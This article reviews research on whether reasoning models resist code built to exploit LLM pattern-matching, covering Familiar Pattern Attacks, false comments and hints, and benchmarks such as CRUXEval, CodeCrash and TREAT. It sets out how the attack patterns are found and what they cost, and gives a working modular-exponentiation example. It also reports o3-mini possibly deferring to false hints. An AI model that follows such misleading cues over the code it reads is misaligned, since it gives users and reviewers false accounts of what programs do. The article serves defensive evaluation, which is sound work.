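# Reasoning Models as a Defence Against Code That Exploits Pattern-Matching

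## Code understanding, familiar patterns and reasoning models

Large language models learn to predict text from large collections that include a good deal of source code. Programmers now use them to summarise programs, search for security flaws and review changes before release. Often the model only reads the code and nobody runs it, so its account depends entirely on that reading. When a program closely resembles a well-known one, the model may make a systematic error, describing the well-known program and missing the detail that makes this one different. An adversary can exploit this by deliberately writing code that resembles a familiar program but behaves differently.

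Since September 2024, AI companies have also offered reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. A model that goes through code step by step ought to notice unusual details, but how reliably it does so has to be tested.

### Text, semantics and two ways to analyse a program

A program's text is the characters in its file, and its semantics is what it does when it runs. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière et al., 2024) gives the example of a short Python function that strips any letters `a` from the end of a string and then strips any letters `e`. For the input `xxxxaaee` it returns `xxxxaa`, because the string ends in `e`, so the first step removes nothing and the second removes only the two `e`s. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered `xxxx`. Someone who skimmed the function and read it as "removes trailing a's and e's" would probably have given the same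 answer.

Static analysis examines a program without running it, as a compiler does when it flags a misspelt variable. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does, as a test suite does. A run yields facts, but only about the inputs somebody tried, and it needs a place where the code can run safely. Static analysis can cover code that nobody is able or willing to run, at the price of working out behaviour from text. (Symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with unknowns in place of concrete inputs, is a more formal relative of both.)

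A language model that reads code without running it is doing static analysis, even when it is asked what the code would produce when run. Unlike a compiler, it has no built-in rules of the programming language to constrain its answer. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, assume that the user relies on this kind of analysis alone. They argue that this is realistic because running code requires valid inputs and a prepared environment, and many automated pipelines skip this step to save time.

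### Output prediction

One way to test whether a model understands a program is to ask it to predict the program's output on a given input without running it. The experimenter then runs the program to check the answer. Output prediction avoids most of the problems with asking for a summary and grading it. Two good summaries of the same program can differ, a vague one can be true of several programs, and a person or another model has to judge the summary.

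Gu and colleagues' benchmark, CRUXEval, is the standard version of the task. They had Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, write about 102,000 Python functions with test inputs, each function using one of 69 functions from Python's standard library. They ran the functions to get the true outputs, removed any that were random, slow or heavy in arithmetic, and drew 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines from the rest. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without taking notes. GPT-4, answering directly, got 63% of the outputs right, and the best open models got 44%.

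The task is limited because its functions are tiny and self-contained, and one input exercises only one path through the code. A model can predict an output correctly and still be wrong about a branch that the input never reached.

### Why a right answer may not show analysis

In training, a model repeatedly sees common algorithms and idioms, such as sorting a list, testing for a prime or checking whether a letter is a vowel, so it can learn to predict the usual result from how the code looks. Bernstein and colleagues use the term abstraction bias for a model's tendency to infer what code does from the pattern it resembles without checking the details. Their evidence is behavioural. They changed the code and observed the models' answers but did not trace the shortcut inside the models, so the bias is best taken as a description of the errors and a plausible explanation for them.

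Recognising a familiar pattern usually gives the right answer, so ordinary tests don't reveal when a model relies on this shortcut. If a function sorts a list correctly, a model that recognises it as a sorting function and a model that follows every swap will both give the sorted list. Testers can distinguish the two models only by using a program that behaves differently from how it looks.

Benchmarks in which the model writes code similarly fail to show how well it follows code. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama further trained on code-writing exercises, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, a popular test of writing short functions, up from its predecessor's 53.7%. But Gu and colleagues found no significant gain over Code Llama on CRUXEval, so the model had improved at writing familiar functions without becoming noticeably better at following them.

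CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and high scores on it now need careful interpretation. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, kept 684 of its programs unchanged and generated ten new inputs for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 99% on the published inputs to 80% on the new ones, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. When Spiess and colleagues reworded the prompt and told the models to track types and possible errors, GPT-5.2 scored 76% on both the published and the new inputs. This is roughly what one would expect if the 99% depended on the benchmark's exact published form, but they did not test this explanation. They attribute part of the fall under the new prompt to GPT-5.2 predicting errors where none occurred, and leave the rest unexplained.

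New test items do not establish that a model understands code either, because it can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports an expert review of the reasoning behind correct output predictions, which found flawed logic in some cases. One response is to test the steps as well as the result. *CodeReasoner* (2025) evaluates models on REval, a benchmark whose questions include whether a given line will run, what value a variable holds after it, and which line runs next. Recognising the function is less help with these questions, although the intermediate states of a sufficiently familiar function may be familiar too.

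### Reasoning models

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Users can prompt an ordinary model to write one. On CRUXEval, this raised GPT-4's score on output prediction from 63% to 82%. Code Llama 13B did not improve, however, and Gu and colleagues found many problems that the weaker models solved when answering directly but got wrong when asked to reason. Even with a chain of thought, GPT-4 failed 54 of the 800 output problems on all ten attempts.

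Reasoning models learn through training to write out a chain of thought. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the first widely available examples, and *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) described them as trained for chain of thought. Developers typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the kinds of chain that end in correct answers. A model that is only prompted to reason writes steps that look like worked solutions, whereas this training puts at least some pressure on the model to write steps that lead to the right result, including steps that go back and correct an earlier mistake.

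There is direct evidence that such training improves output prediction. Spiess and colleagues compared several small open models with versions of the same models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. On the published CRUXEval inputs, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 36% to 65%, and Qwen2.5 Math 7B from 35% to 65%. Some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. In the same study, a version of Qwen2.5 14B tuned only to follow instructions scored 47%, against 22% for the untuned model, so learning how to respond to a question raises scores a lot by itself on this task.

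Reasoning step by step can plausibly protect a model against code that exploits pattern-matching. Suppose a vowel check compares a letter with the string `aeioAEIOU`, which is missing the lower-case `u`. A model that answers at once will tend to give the usual answer, that `u` is a vowel, while one that writes out the comparison letter by letter reaches the end of the string without a match. But the model predicts each step just as it predicts the answer, so it can still write "`u` is a vowel, so the check succeeds" as one of its steps.

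Reasoning models also reason more on some requests than on others. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, lists effort settings from `none` to `xhigh` and explains that the models use fewer tokens (units of text) on simpler tasks. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes how Claude judges the complexity of each request and decides whether to think at all. At the default setting it almost always thinks, but at medium or low effort it may skip thinking on simple queries. This could matter a great deal for familiar-looking code, since a textbook function with one altered character presumably looks like a simple query. This is an inference from the documentation, and neither company has reported measuring the effect.

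Effort settings also make published results harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's default effort is `none`, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Spiess and colleagues used default settings and state no effort level, so their GPT-5.2 figures probably describe a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. They were surprised that the much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 97% on the new inputs, 17 points above GPT-5.2, and suggested that compressing the smaller model had made it generalise better. A simpler possible explanation is that Nano was reasoning and GPT-5.2 was not. In the later *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI advises developers who use `none` or `minimal` to switch to `low`, and suggests `medium` for new projects.

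### Three kinds of misleading input

An altered pattern is familiar code with a small edit that changes its result. The vowel check is an example from Bernstein and colleagues:

`return c in "aeioAEIOU"`

The function returns false for `u`, but a model relying on resemblance to familiar code predicts true. In a Familiar Pattern Attack, an adversary adds an altered pattern to a larger program, without changing the program's behaviour, so that the model misjudges which code runs.

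A misleading cue is a name, comment or message that suggests behaviour the code does not have. CRUXEval contains an accidental one:

`def f(prefix, s): return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`

Python's `removeprefix` takes the string to trim first and the prefix to remove second. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a function passes it `prefix` first and `s` second, so it tries to remove `s` from the start of `prefix`. When `prefix` is `hymi` and `s` is a longer string that begins with `hymi`, the function returns `hymi`, because the longer string is not a prefix of the shorter one. GPT-4 with a chain of thought removed `hymi` from the longer string instead. Gu and colleagues think the variable name might have misled it, though one case can't support a stronger conclusion.

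A meaning-preserving rewrite changes the text of a program and leaves its behaviour alone. Renaming a variable is the most common kind; another is to turn a comparison round:

`if x > 0` becomes `if 0 < x`

Rewrites such as renaming variables leave the correct answer unchanged, and the danger is that the model's answer changes, whereas an altered pattern changes the correct answer and the model may not notice. Results on one kind of input are therefore weak evidence about the other. A model that worked purely by recognising algorithms might do very well on renamed variables, since a sorting function with odd names still has the structure of a sorting function, but it would fail on nearly every altered pattern. Stability under rewrites is useful, but it does not protect against small edits that change what the code does.

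### What a reliable defence would have to do

Whether reasoning is a reliable defence depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Does average accuracy hold up on misleading inputs?
2. Does it hold up against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and selects inputs that defeat it?
3. Does the user learn when the defence has failed?

Average accuracy is the easiest kind to measure and the one most studies report, but it can hide how many programs a model sometimes gets wrong. GPT-5.2 was right on 81% of all the original and new inputs that Spiess and colleagues tried, but it was right on every input for only 56% of the programs. For the other 44%, someone who could choose among about ten inputs would have found one that produced a wrong answer, even though these were random variations not designed to mislead. Gemini 3 Pro was right on every input for 97% of programs, so the gap between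 the two measures is not inevitable.

An attacker who searches on purpose should do better than random variation. In exploratory tests by Bernstein and colleagues, reasoning models caught most of the altered patterns that had fooled ordinary models, yet one surviving pattern cut their success rate from 100% to 13%. An attacker needs only the patterns that survive. (Bernstein and colleagues use the phrase "adaptive adversary" for someone else, a person who knows about the attack and warns the model.)

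The third question gets less attention, though it may be the most practical one for users. A tool that fails on a tenth of programs is more usable if it flags those programs. Readers might be able to catch failures by checking a reasoning model's full chain of thought, but OpenAI does not release this for its models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. A summary can easily leave out the comparison that went wrong.

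When Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 inputs that crash the program, it identified the error 15% of the time and otherwise mentioned no error. The prompt asked for an output value and did not mention that the program might crash. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised GPT-5.2's rate to 81% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 49% to 98%. Much of the problem therefore lay in the prompt, but a user who does not suspect a crash has no particular reason to ask about one.

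## Small changes inside familiar code

The vowel check with the missing `u` comes from one of the most direct tests of whether a model reads code or merely recognises it. Bernstein and colleagues released the work in August 2025, revised it that December and presented it at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Their results for ordinary models stayed the same over that time. Reasoning models caught most of the altered patterns in August, but by 2026 the team had a set of patterns that these models got wrong about seven times in ten.

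### What makes a pattern altered

The definition starts from a familiar function, P, that always receives the same input, so its result never varies. P′ is the same function with a small edit. Write exec(P) for what the function returns when it runs, and f(P) for what a model f takes it to return. Then P′ is an altered pattern for that model if

exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) while f(P′) ≈ f(P).

This means the edit changes the real result but not the model's answer. The second half uses ≈ rather than =, presumably because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

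In the vowel check, P is `return c in "aeiouAEIOU"`, P′ is the same line without the lower-case `u`, and the input is `u`. P returns true, but P′ returns false because Python treats `U` as a different character. A model that answers "true" for both meets the second half of the definition.

Whether the change misleads a model depends on both the input and the model. If the program checked `e`, both versions would return true despite the missing letter, and a model that detects the missing letter has just found a bug. An altered pattern is therefore always something that at least one model has got wrong, which affects how to read the accuracy figures below.

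Bernstein and colleagues give another example in their conference slides: a function that finds the n-th prime number and then subtracts 1. For n = 5, the function returns 10, because the fifth prime is 11. A model that recognises the prime-finding code but misses the subtraction answers 11.

Misreading one value is usually a small mistake, but in a Familiar Pattern Attack that value decides which branch of the program runs. The model then describes code as running when it doesn't, or leaves out code that does run. For example, it might report that a program sanitizes user input when that step never happens.

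Bernstein and colleagues class the attack as a kind of adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. They distinguish it from obfuscation, which uses encrypted strings or tangled jumps to make code hard to read. Obfuscated code looks suspicious, whereas an altered pattern is short, readable and ordinary. The researchers assume that people would overlook it too, at least in a large codebase, but did not test this.

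### The main experiment

The programs were 50 Python functions that language models had written for tasks such as data validation, arithmetic and text processing. Bernstein and colleagues left out any program with a success rate below 65% before modification, so that failures under attack would not just reflect hard programs. They then took the first ten altered patterns found by an automatic search using GPT-4o. The search had not used the 50 programs.

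OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each predicted the output of all 500 combinations of program and pattern ten times, giving 5,000 answers per model. Another language model extracted the final answer from each response, and the score was the share of answers that matched the program's actual output.

Adding any code to a program might lower accuracy simply because the model has more to read. As a control, the team also added the familiar patterns unaltered, again without changing what the programs did.

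| Model | Original program | With unaltered pattern | With altered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |
| Average | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |

The extra code lowered the models' scores by about three points on average, and the small edit lowered them by another seventy. GPT-4o was wrong more than 90% of the time on programs it had mostly got right before.

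The team allowed the models to write out a chain of thought, and they tended to write full ones, so a second model had to find the final answer. On the ordinary functions of CRUXEval, a chain of thought had raised GPT-4's score by 19 points. Here the models could also use one, but they still mostly failed. Bernstein and colleagues do not report what the chains contained, so it is unclear whether the models skipped the edited line or read it and got it wrong.

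GPT-4o scored the lowest of the three, as expected, because the search kept only patterns that it had failed on. The scores for Claude and Gemini are better evidence of a general weakness, since neither model was used in the search, yet both scored more than 65 points lower than on the original programs. An attacker would therefore not need to know which model a reviewer uses. In the slides, Bernstein and colleagues attribute the transfer between models to similar training data, which is plausible, although they did not test it.

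The programs were short and self-contained, and the altered functions had fixed inputs. Much real code takes its values from users or files while it runs, so a reviewer has to consider all the values that might arrive. These differences could bias the results either way. A model might do worse on a long file because it has many more lines to skim, but a model with a specific question about one function might read it more closely than the models did here.

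Two further tests used tasks closer to everyday work. In one, Bernstein and colleagues asked the three models to rewrite the 50 programs so that they looked like another developer's work but behaved the same. The share of rewrites that kept the right behaviour was 84.3% with unaltered patterns and 49.7% with altered ones. In the other, the models used only a web page's source code to summarise what the page would display. The altered patterns controlled irrelevant text, about pizza recipes for example, that no visitor would see. The share of correct summaries fell from 65.5% to 12.0%.

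GPT-4o scored worst at predicting outputs but best at rewriting, with 71.9% against 45.8% for Gemini and 31.5% for Claude. One possible reason is that a model can copy an edited line without understanding it, whereas predicting the output or summarising the code requires working out what the line does. If so, a correct rewrite is weak evidence that the model has understood the program.

### What the models were relying on

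Bernstein and colleagues attribute these failures to abstraction bias. They tested several rival explanations, the simplest being that the models relied on names. A model could guess that a function called `sort` sorts without looking any further.

To check this, Bernstein and colleagues replaced every identifier in the patterns (the names of functions and variables) with random strings. They write that the "attack success rate" rose from 11.7% to 18.9%. This must be a slip, because their stated measure is the model's accuracy, and an attack success rate of 11.7% would contradict their main result. If the figures are accuracy, removing the names helped the models by only about seven points, and they still got roughly four in five answers wrong. The models could still follow code with random names when the pattern was unaltered, getting 87.6% right compared with 95.2% when the names were intact.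 So the names account for at most a small part of the effect.

Alternatively, the models may have memorised particular pieces of Python. The team translated the patterns by hand into C, Rust and Go. They kept the edit but wrote the code as a programmer in each language would. For instance, a search for a letter in a string might become a list of separate cases.

| Language | Unaltered pattern, average | Altered, GPT-4o | Altered, Claude 3.5 | Altered, Gemini 2.0 |
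|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.3% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 24.1% |
| C | 79.5% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 26.1% |
| Rust | 78.9% | 12.1% | 9.2% | 36.4% |
| Go | 79.0% | 24.1% | 14.6% | 26.7% |

The attack worked in all four languages, which makes it unlikely that the models were recalling one particular Python text, though they have presumably also seen the same algorithms many times in C, Rust and Go. The smaller differences in this table probably don't mean much. In C, Claude scored 62.0% on the original programs and 80.3% once they contained an unaltered pattern, and there is no obvious reason why irrelevant code would raise the score by 18 points. A fall of fifty points or more is much harder to explain as noise.

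Warning the models did not improve their average accuracy on altered patterns, as it should have if they had been careless. Accuracy was 16.7% both with and without the warning. Gemini gained about three points, Claude lost about two and GPT-4o lost less than one. The warning, written by Bernstein and colleagues, explained that language models sometimes skip over bugs in familiar code and that an adversary could exploit this. It gave an example in which a test for odd numbers had become a test for even ones, and told the model to examine all the code critically.

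That is a striking result, but it covers only one warning, and the warning did not tell the models how to check. An instruction to write down the value of every variable after every line might have done better. The reported figures also cover only the three ordinary models. A reasoning model might make more use of a warning, because it can respond by spending longer on the code, but Bernstein and colleagues give no figures for this in their slides. (The slides call the 16.7% "detection", which is misleading. It is the share of outputs that the models predicted correctly, and nobody asked them to report suspicious code.)

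The one remaining rival explanation is that the ordinary models could not reliably follow code this complex, and got the unaltered patterns right only because they recognised them. The control score of 86.3% doesn't rule this out, because recognition alone gives the right answer on unaltered code. Testing the models on equally complex but unfamiliar functions would separate the two explanations. If they did well on those and badly on the altered patterns, familiarity would clearly be the cause.

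This affects which defences look promising. If a model can follow the code but doesn't, a good instruction might be enough. If it can't, a warning won't help and the model needs to get better at working through programs step by step, which training for reasoning might achieve. The failed warning fits this second possibility at least as well as it fits abstraction bias. Both could also be true, for different models or patterns.

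Bernstein and colleagues noticed that some familiar functions are much easier to exploit than others. Edited vowel checks and prime tests readily misled the models, while edited functions that approximate π often did not. They suggest that the difference depends on how confidently a model identifies the function, but leave the question open.

They also consider and reject removing repeated code from the training data so that the bias never forms. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many different ways, so finding all the copies would require a tool that understands what code does. Many of these patterns are also so basic that a model trained without them would probably be worse at programming. They did not train a model to test this argument.

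### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Bernstein and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main experiments because they considered them too slow and expensive for people who analyse large amounts of code. They did test some of their patterns on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they do not give the exact share these models caught. The only surviving pattern they describe is an edit to a function for modular exponentiation.

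Modular exponentiation raises a number to a power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by another number, the modulus. For example, 3 to the 4th is 81, and with a modulus of 5 the answer is 1. In many versions the modulus is optional. A common implementation begins by reducing the base (here 3), but only if there is a modulus:

`if mod: base %= mod`

The instruction `base %= mod` replaces the base with its remainder after division by the modulus. Without a modulus, Python skips the instruction and the base stays as it was. The altered version puts everything into one expression:

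`base %= mod if mod else base`

In this expression, Python first chooses what to divide by, using the modulus if there is one and the base itself if there isn't. It then always performs the division, so without a modulus it divides the base by itself and the remainder is 0. A reader could easily take the expression to mean "reduce the base if there is a modulus, and otherwise leave it alone".

The rest of a typical function repeatedly squares the base and halves the exponent. For 3 to the 4th with no modulus, the two versions go as follows:

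| Step | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the base | 3 | 0 |
| Square it; exponent falls from 4 to 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Square it again; exponent falls from 2 to 1 | 81 | 0 |
| Returned result | 81 | 0 |

The two versions agree when there is a modulus, so a test suite that always supplied one would never reveal the edit. An attack built on this pattern cut the reasoning models' average accuracy from 100% to 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 20%, and Claude Opus 4.1 got nothing right.

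The fall is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure of 13% deserves little weight. If the average covers only the three named models, o3 must also have scored about 20%. Ten attempts per model, with two, two and no correct answers, would produce exactly these numbers. Bernstein and colleagues don't state how many attempts they made or whether they turned on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude reasons at length only when the user asks for it, so it may have scored zero without reasoning at all.

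They also tried the same one-line form by hand in other functions, where it did not mislead the models. This is the closest the study comes to the missing control with unfamiliar code. It suggests that the models could interpret the expression and went wrong only inside a familiar function, which supports abstraction bias, at least for reasoning models. However, the check was informal, and no numbers are reported for it.

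The claim about reasoning models became stronger in the later versions. The only models named in the August abstract were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. In the December revision, Bernstein and colleagues state that the attack is effective against "basic and reasoning models", and Bernstein, Beste and colleagues repeat this in the abstract published by NDSS.

The numbers are in the slides. Bernstein and colleagues report there that the patterns they found with ordinary models struggle to deceive strong reasoning models, which agrees with the August result. They then used patterns generated by reasoning models such as o3. On these, the pooled accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 with extended thinking fell from 97.8% to 29.0%. The three ordinary models fell from 89.1% to 14.0%. (The slides also report successful attacks on two coding agents.)

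Under attack, the reasoning models were right about twice as often as the ordinary models, and they were also better on the original programs. But their accuracy under attack was still only 29%, which is too low to rely on for code review.

The slides give only the pooled figure, not each model's result. This matters because o3 helped generate the patterns and was also one of the three models tested. If o3 got every answer wrong, as a model might on patterns chosen to defeat it, the other two would have averaged 43.5% correct (assuming each model counts equally). If o3 did as well as the others, all three were at about 29%. Even in the case most favourable to Gemini and Claude, the two together were wrong more than half the time on patterns from another company's model.

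The slides give no result for reasoning models with the unaltered patterns, so some of the fall from 97.8% could come from the added code. The added code accounted for about three points of the fall for ordinary models. It seems unlikely to have a large effect on reasoning models, which are generally better at following code.

No one appears to have published a replication of the attack on models released in 2026. The results therefore describe models that were current in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A replication would need new patterns, because the original samples are online and a newer model could have been trained on them and might recognise them as known tricks. It would also need to search for patterns that defeat the new model, because in August 2025 patterns found with a weaker model made the stronger models look safer than they were.

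### How selection turns rare failures into an attack

The August and 2026 results are compatible because the reasoning models were tested in August on patterns that had defeated GPT-4o and in 2026 on patterns that a reasoning model had generated. An attacker needs only patterns that work, so the important measure is how long it takes to find one.

Bernstein and colleagues' automatic search quickly found patterns that work against GPT-4o. It made 1,000 attempts in each of two settings, one imitating real-world code and the other textbook algorithms. It found 81 working patterns in one and 88 in the other, a success rate of about 8.5%. The number found was still climbing steadily at the end, which suggests that there are far too many to list and block. Each attempt cost about one cent, so each working pattern cost about 12 cents, which is more than the two to five cents the team states but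 still very little.

Suppose that a share p of candidates work and that each try is independent of the others. The chance that all of n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 8.5%, the chance that at least one candidate works passes 95% at 34 tries. A reasoning model might be far harder to mislead, with only 0.5% of candidates working. This figure is an illustration, as no one has published the real one.

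| Share of candidates that work | Tries for a 95% chance of at least one success | Cost at one cent per try |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (GPT-4o, measured) | 34 | $0.34 |
| 0.5% (assumed) | 598 | $5.98 |
| 0.05% (assumed) | 5,990 | $59.90 |

The attacker needs about 3/p tries, so making a model ten times harder to mislead makes the search about ten times longer. Reasoning models also cost more per answer. But even at twenty cents a try, 598 tries cost about $120, which is not much of an obstacle to someone with a serious reason to deceive a code reviewer.

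An ordinary evaluation can miss this problem. Suppose testers try 100 randomly chosen edits on the model with the 0.5% failure rate. The chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the testers would probably record a perfect score for a model that an attacker could defeat after a few hundred tries.

Assuming that candidate edits are independent probably makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. An automatic search tends to return to similar ideas, so the 500th candidate may add little to the first 499. A good reasoning model might also never miss certain kinds of edits, in which case trying more of them achieves nothing. Some apparent successes will also be random mistakes that do not recur, though this problem was evidently small for GPT-4o, which still failed about 91% of the time in repeated tests on new programs.

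An attacker can reuse the patterns found in one search for many attacks. The ten patterns in the main experiment worked across 50 programs that were not used to find them, and on models from two other companies. Defenders can reduce this advantage by changing models, as most of the patterns that worked against GPT-4o failed against the reasoning models of 2025. The attacker then has to search again, using a model at least as strong as the defender's new one.

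Because the patterns were selected for being missed by o3, the 29.0% also doesn't estimate how often a reasoning model misreads code with a small mistake in it. Accidental mistakes aren't selected this way, so a reasoning model should catch a much larger share of them. How much larger is unknown, because the team did not report how many candidates the reasoning models caught for each one they missed. That ratio matters more than the 29.0% to people reviewing their colleagues' code. The results on selected patterns are the better guide when the code comes from a stranger who may want to deceive the reviewer.

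## Misleading names and comments, and rewrites that keep the meaning

Altered patterns mislead a model by changing what familiar code returns. Misleading names and comments, and rewrites that keep the meaning, change only the text, so the correct answer stays the same. The experimenter can easily check this by running both versions and comparing the results.

Before ChatGPT, researchers had shown that an adversary could mislead code models just by renaming identifiers, as He, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*. Spiess and colleagues list other early tests on models that classified code or wrote captions for it. Those models output only an answer, so the tests could not show whether reasoning protected them.

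### Chain of thought against clutter and false comments

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed of the newer tests, gave 17 ordinary models 1,279 problems in which they had to predict a program's output. 800 came from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench, whose programs are solutions people submitted to the exercise site LeetCode. The team removed any existing comments, applied one kind of edit at a time and ran each edited program to check that it still worked.

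The structural edits replaced identifiers with neutral placeholders, rewrote conditions in a longer but equivalent form, or added irrelevant code, such as a branch that can never run or a function that nothing calls. Another version combined all three.

The other edits added misleading cues. GPT-4o wrote generic false messages, which the team filtered by hand and inserted as comments beside loops, conditions and return statements. Another edit added similar messages as print statements. The last added a false hint, a comment making a plausible but wrong claim about what the particular program does or returns.

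When the models answered directly, the combined structural edits lowered their scores by 14.0 percentage points on average. False comments lowered them by 13.5 points, false print statements by 13.3 and false hints by 11.1. Among the structural edits, rewriting the conditions lowered scores by only 1.6 points, while adding irrelevant code lowered them by 6.5.

Renaming lowered scores more when the original names were meaningful. The drop was 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`, and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench, where the function names are descriptive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost more than 16 points on LiveCodeBench. A descriptive name presumably helps a model recall a well-known exercise and its usual solution, much as a familiar pattern does.

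Lam and colleagues then had the same models write a chain of thought. The table shows the average share of original accuracy the models lost, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss.

| Edit | Loss when answering directly | Loss with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| All structural edits | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |

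The average loss over the four, with structural edits counting for half, fell from 23.2% to 13.7%. (The published version of *CodeCrash* gives 23.2% and 13.8%.) The chain of thought also raised accuracy on the clean programs. GPT-4o's accuracy on these rose from 68.8% to 91.8%, and its average loss under the edits fell from 18.1% to 4.2%.

The improvement was largest for false hints. A model that has worked out the result itself can compare it with the hint, whereas one that answers at once may just repeat the hint. Print statements were harder to deal with. A model tracing a program can skip comments because they don't run, but print statements do, and Lam and colleagues found that the models usually carried the printed message into their reasoning.

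Chain of thought made some weaker models more vulnerable to false print statements. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 42% of its accuracy when it reasoned in steps, compared with 32% when it answered directly. For Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the loss rose from 33% with direct answers to 43% with chain of thought. Both models were still more accurate on clean code when they wrote out steps.

### Reasoning models under the same edits

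*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied these edits to newer models. Three of its researchers had also worked on *CodeCrash*, so it is not a fully independent check, but it used new programs from two other exercise sites, HackerRank and GeeksforGeeks. It tested seven reasoning models with thinking turned on and nine other models that answered directly. The losses are again shares of each model's original accuracy.

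| Model | Original accuracy | Structural edits | False comments | False prints | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | −1.5% | −2.5% | −1.5% | −5.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6% | −4.4% | −4.9% | −3.4% | −3.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
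| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| Nine models answering directly (average) | 68.5% | −14.9% | −22.7% | −26.6% | −21.7% |

Across all four edits, the reasoning models lost 4.6% on average and the non-reasoning models lost 21.5%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, while GPT-4o lost 20.7% and DeepSeek-V3 lost 28.3%.

This is good evidence that the best reasoning models of 2025 coped well with such edits, but it doesn't show how much reasoning helped. Gao and colleagues did not test any model both with and without thinking. The reasoning models were also mostly newer, and the others might have done better with a chain of thought, as in Lam and colleagues' test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering directly, lost 6.7%, about the same as the newer Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on (6.5%).

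Not all the reasoning models were safe. False comments lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 97.6% to about 71%, and o4-mini's from 99% to about 86%. Being larger did not protect Qwen3-235B, since the much smaller Qwen3-32B lost only 4.9%. The comments were generic and not tuned to any particular model, so an attacker who could try several and keep the most effective would presumably do more damage.

Gao and colleagues write that misleading comments caused the largest drop, at 20.0%, but their results table shows average drops of 16.0% for comments and 16.5% for print statements across all sixteen models. For the reasoning models alone, comments were the most harmful edit, with a drop of 7.4%, mainly because of Qwen3-235B and o4-mini.

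Lam and colleagues had tested an earlier set of reasoning models, and they ran one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, at both low and high effort. That gives a direct comparison of shorter and longer reasoning by the same model. These are the accuracies on the 479 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Model | Original | Structural edits | False comments | False prints | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 98.3% | 86.6% | 95.4% | 79.3% |
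| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 99.4% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 98.7% | 94.4% | 97.1% | 97.9% |

When ordinary models answered these problems directly, structural clutter lowered their scores by 15.5 points. It lowered no reasoning model's score by more than 1.3 points. Longer reasoning also more than halved the drop in o3-mini's score caused by false comments.

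With false hints, the result was reversed. At high effort, o3-mini used about eleven times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort and got 37 more problems wrong. The same happened on CRUXEval, by a smaller margin. Each setting had only one run, but a difference of 37 problems is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with a prompted chain of thought, got 94.8% of the same hinted problems right.

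The token limit explains at most part of the 28-point drop in accuracy. The team capped o3-mini at 20,000 tokens, and at least one answer reached the cap. But the average was 3,767 tokens, so no more than 19% of the answers can have reached it, and many of the wrong answers must have been complete.

Lam and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify confusion when a hint contradicts the code. o3-mini may instead have treated the hint as information from the user and deferred to it, with more thinking giving it more chances to find a justification. We can't tell which explanation is right without the full chain of thought, which OpenAI withholds. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost only about a point, so this is not a weakness of reasoning models in general.

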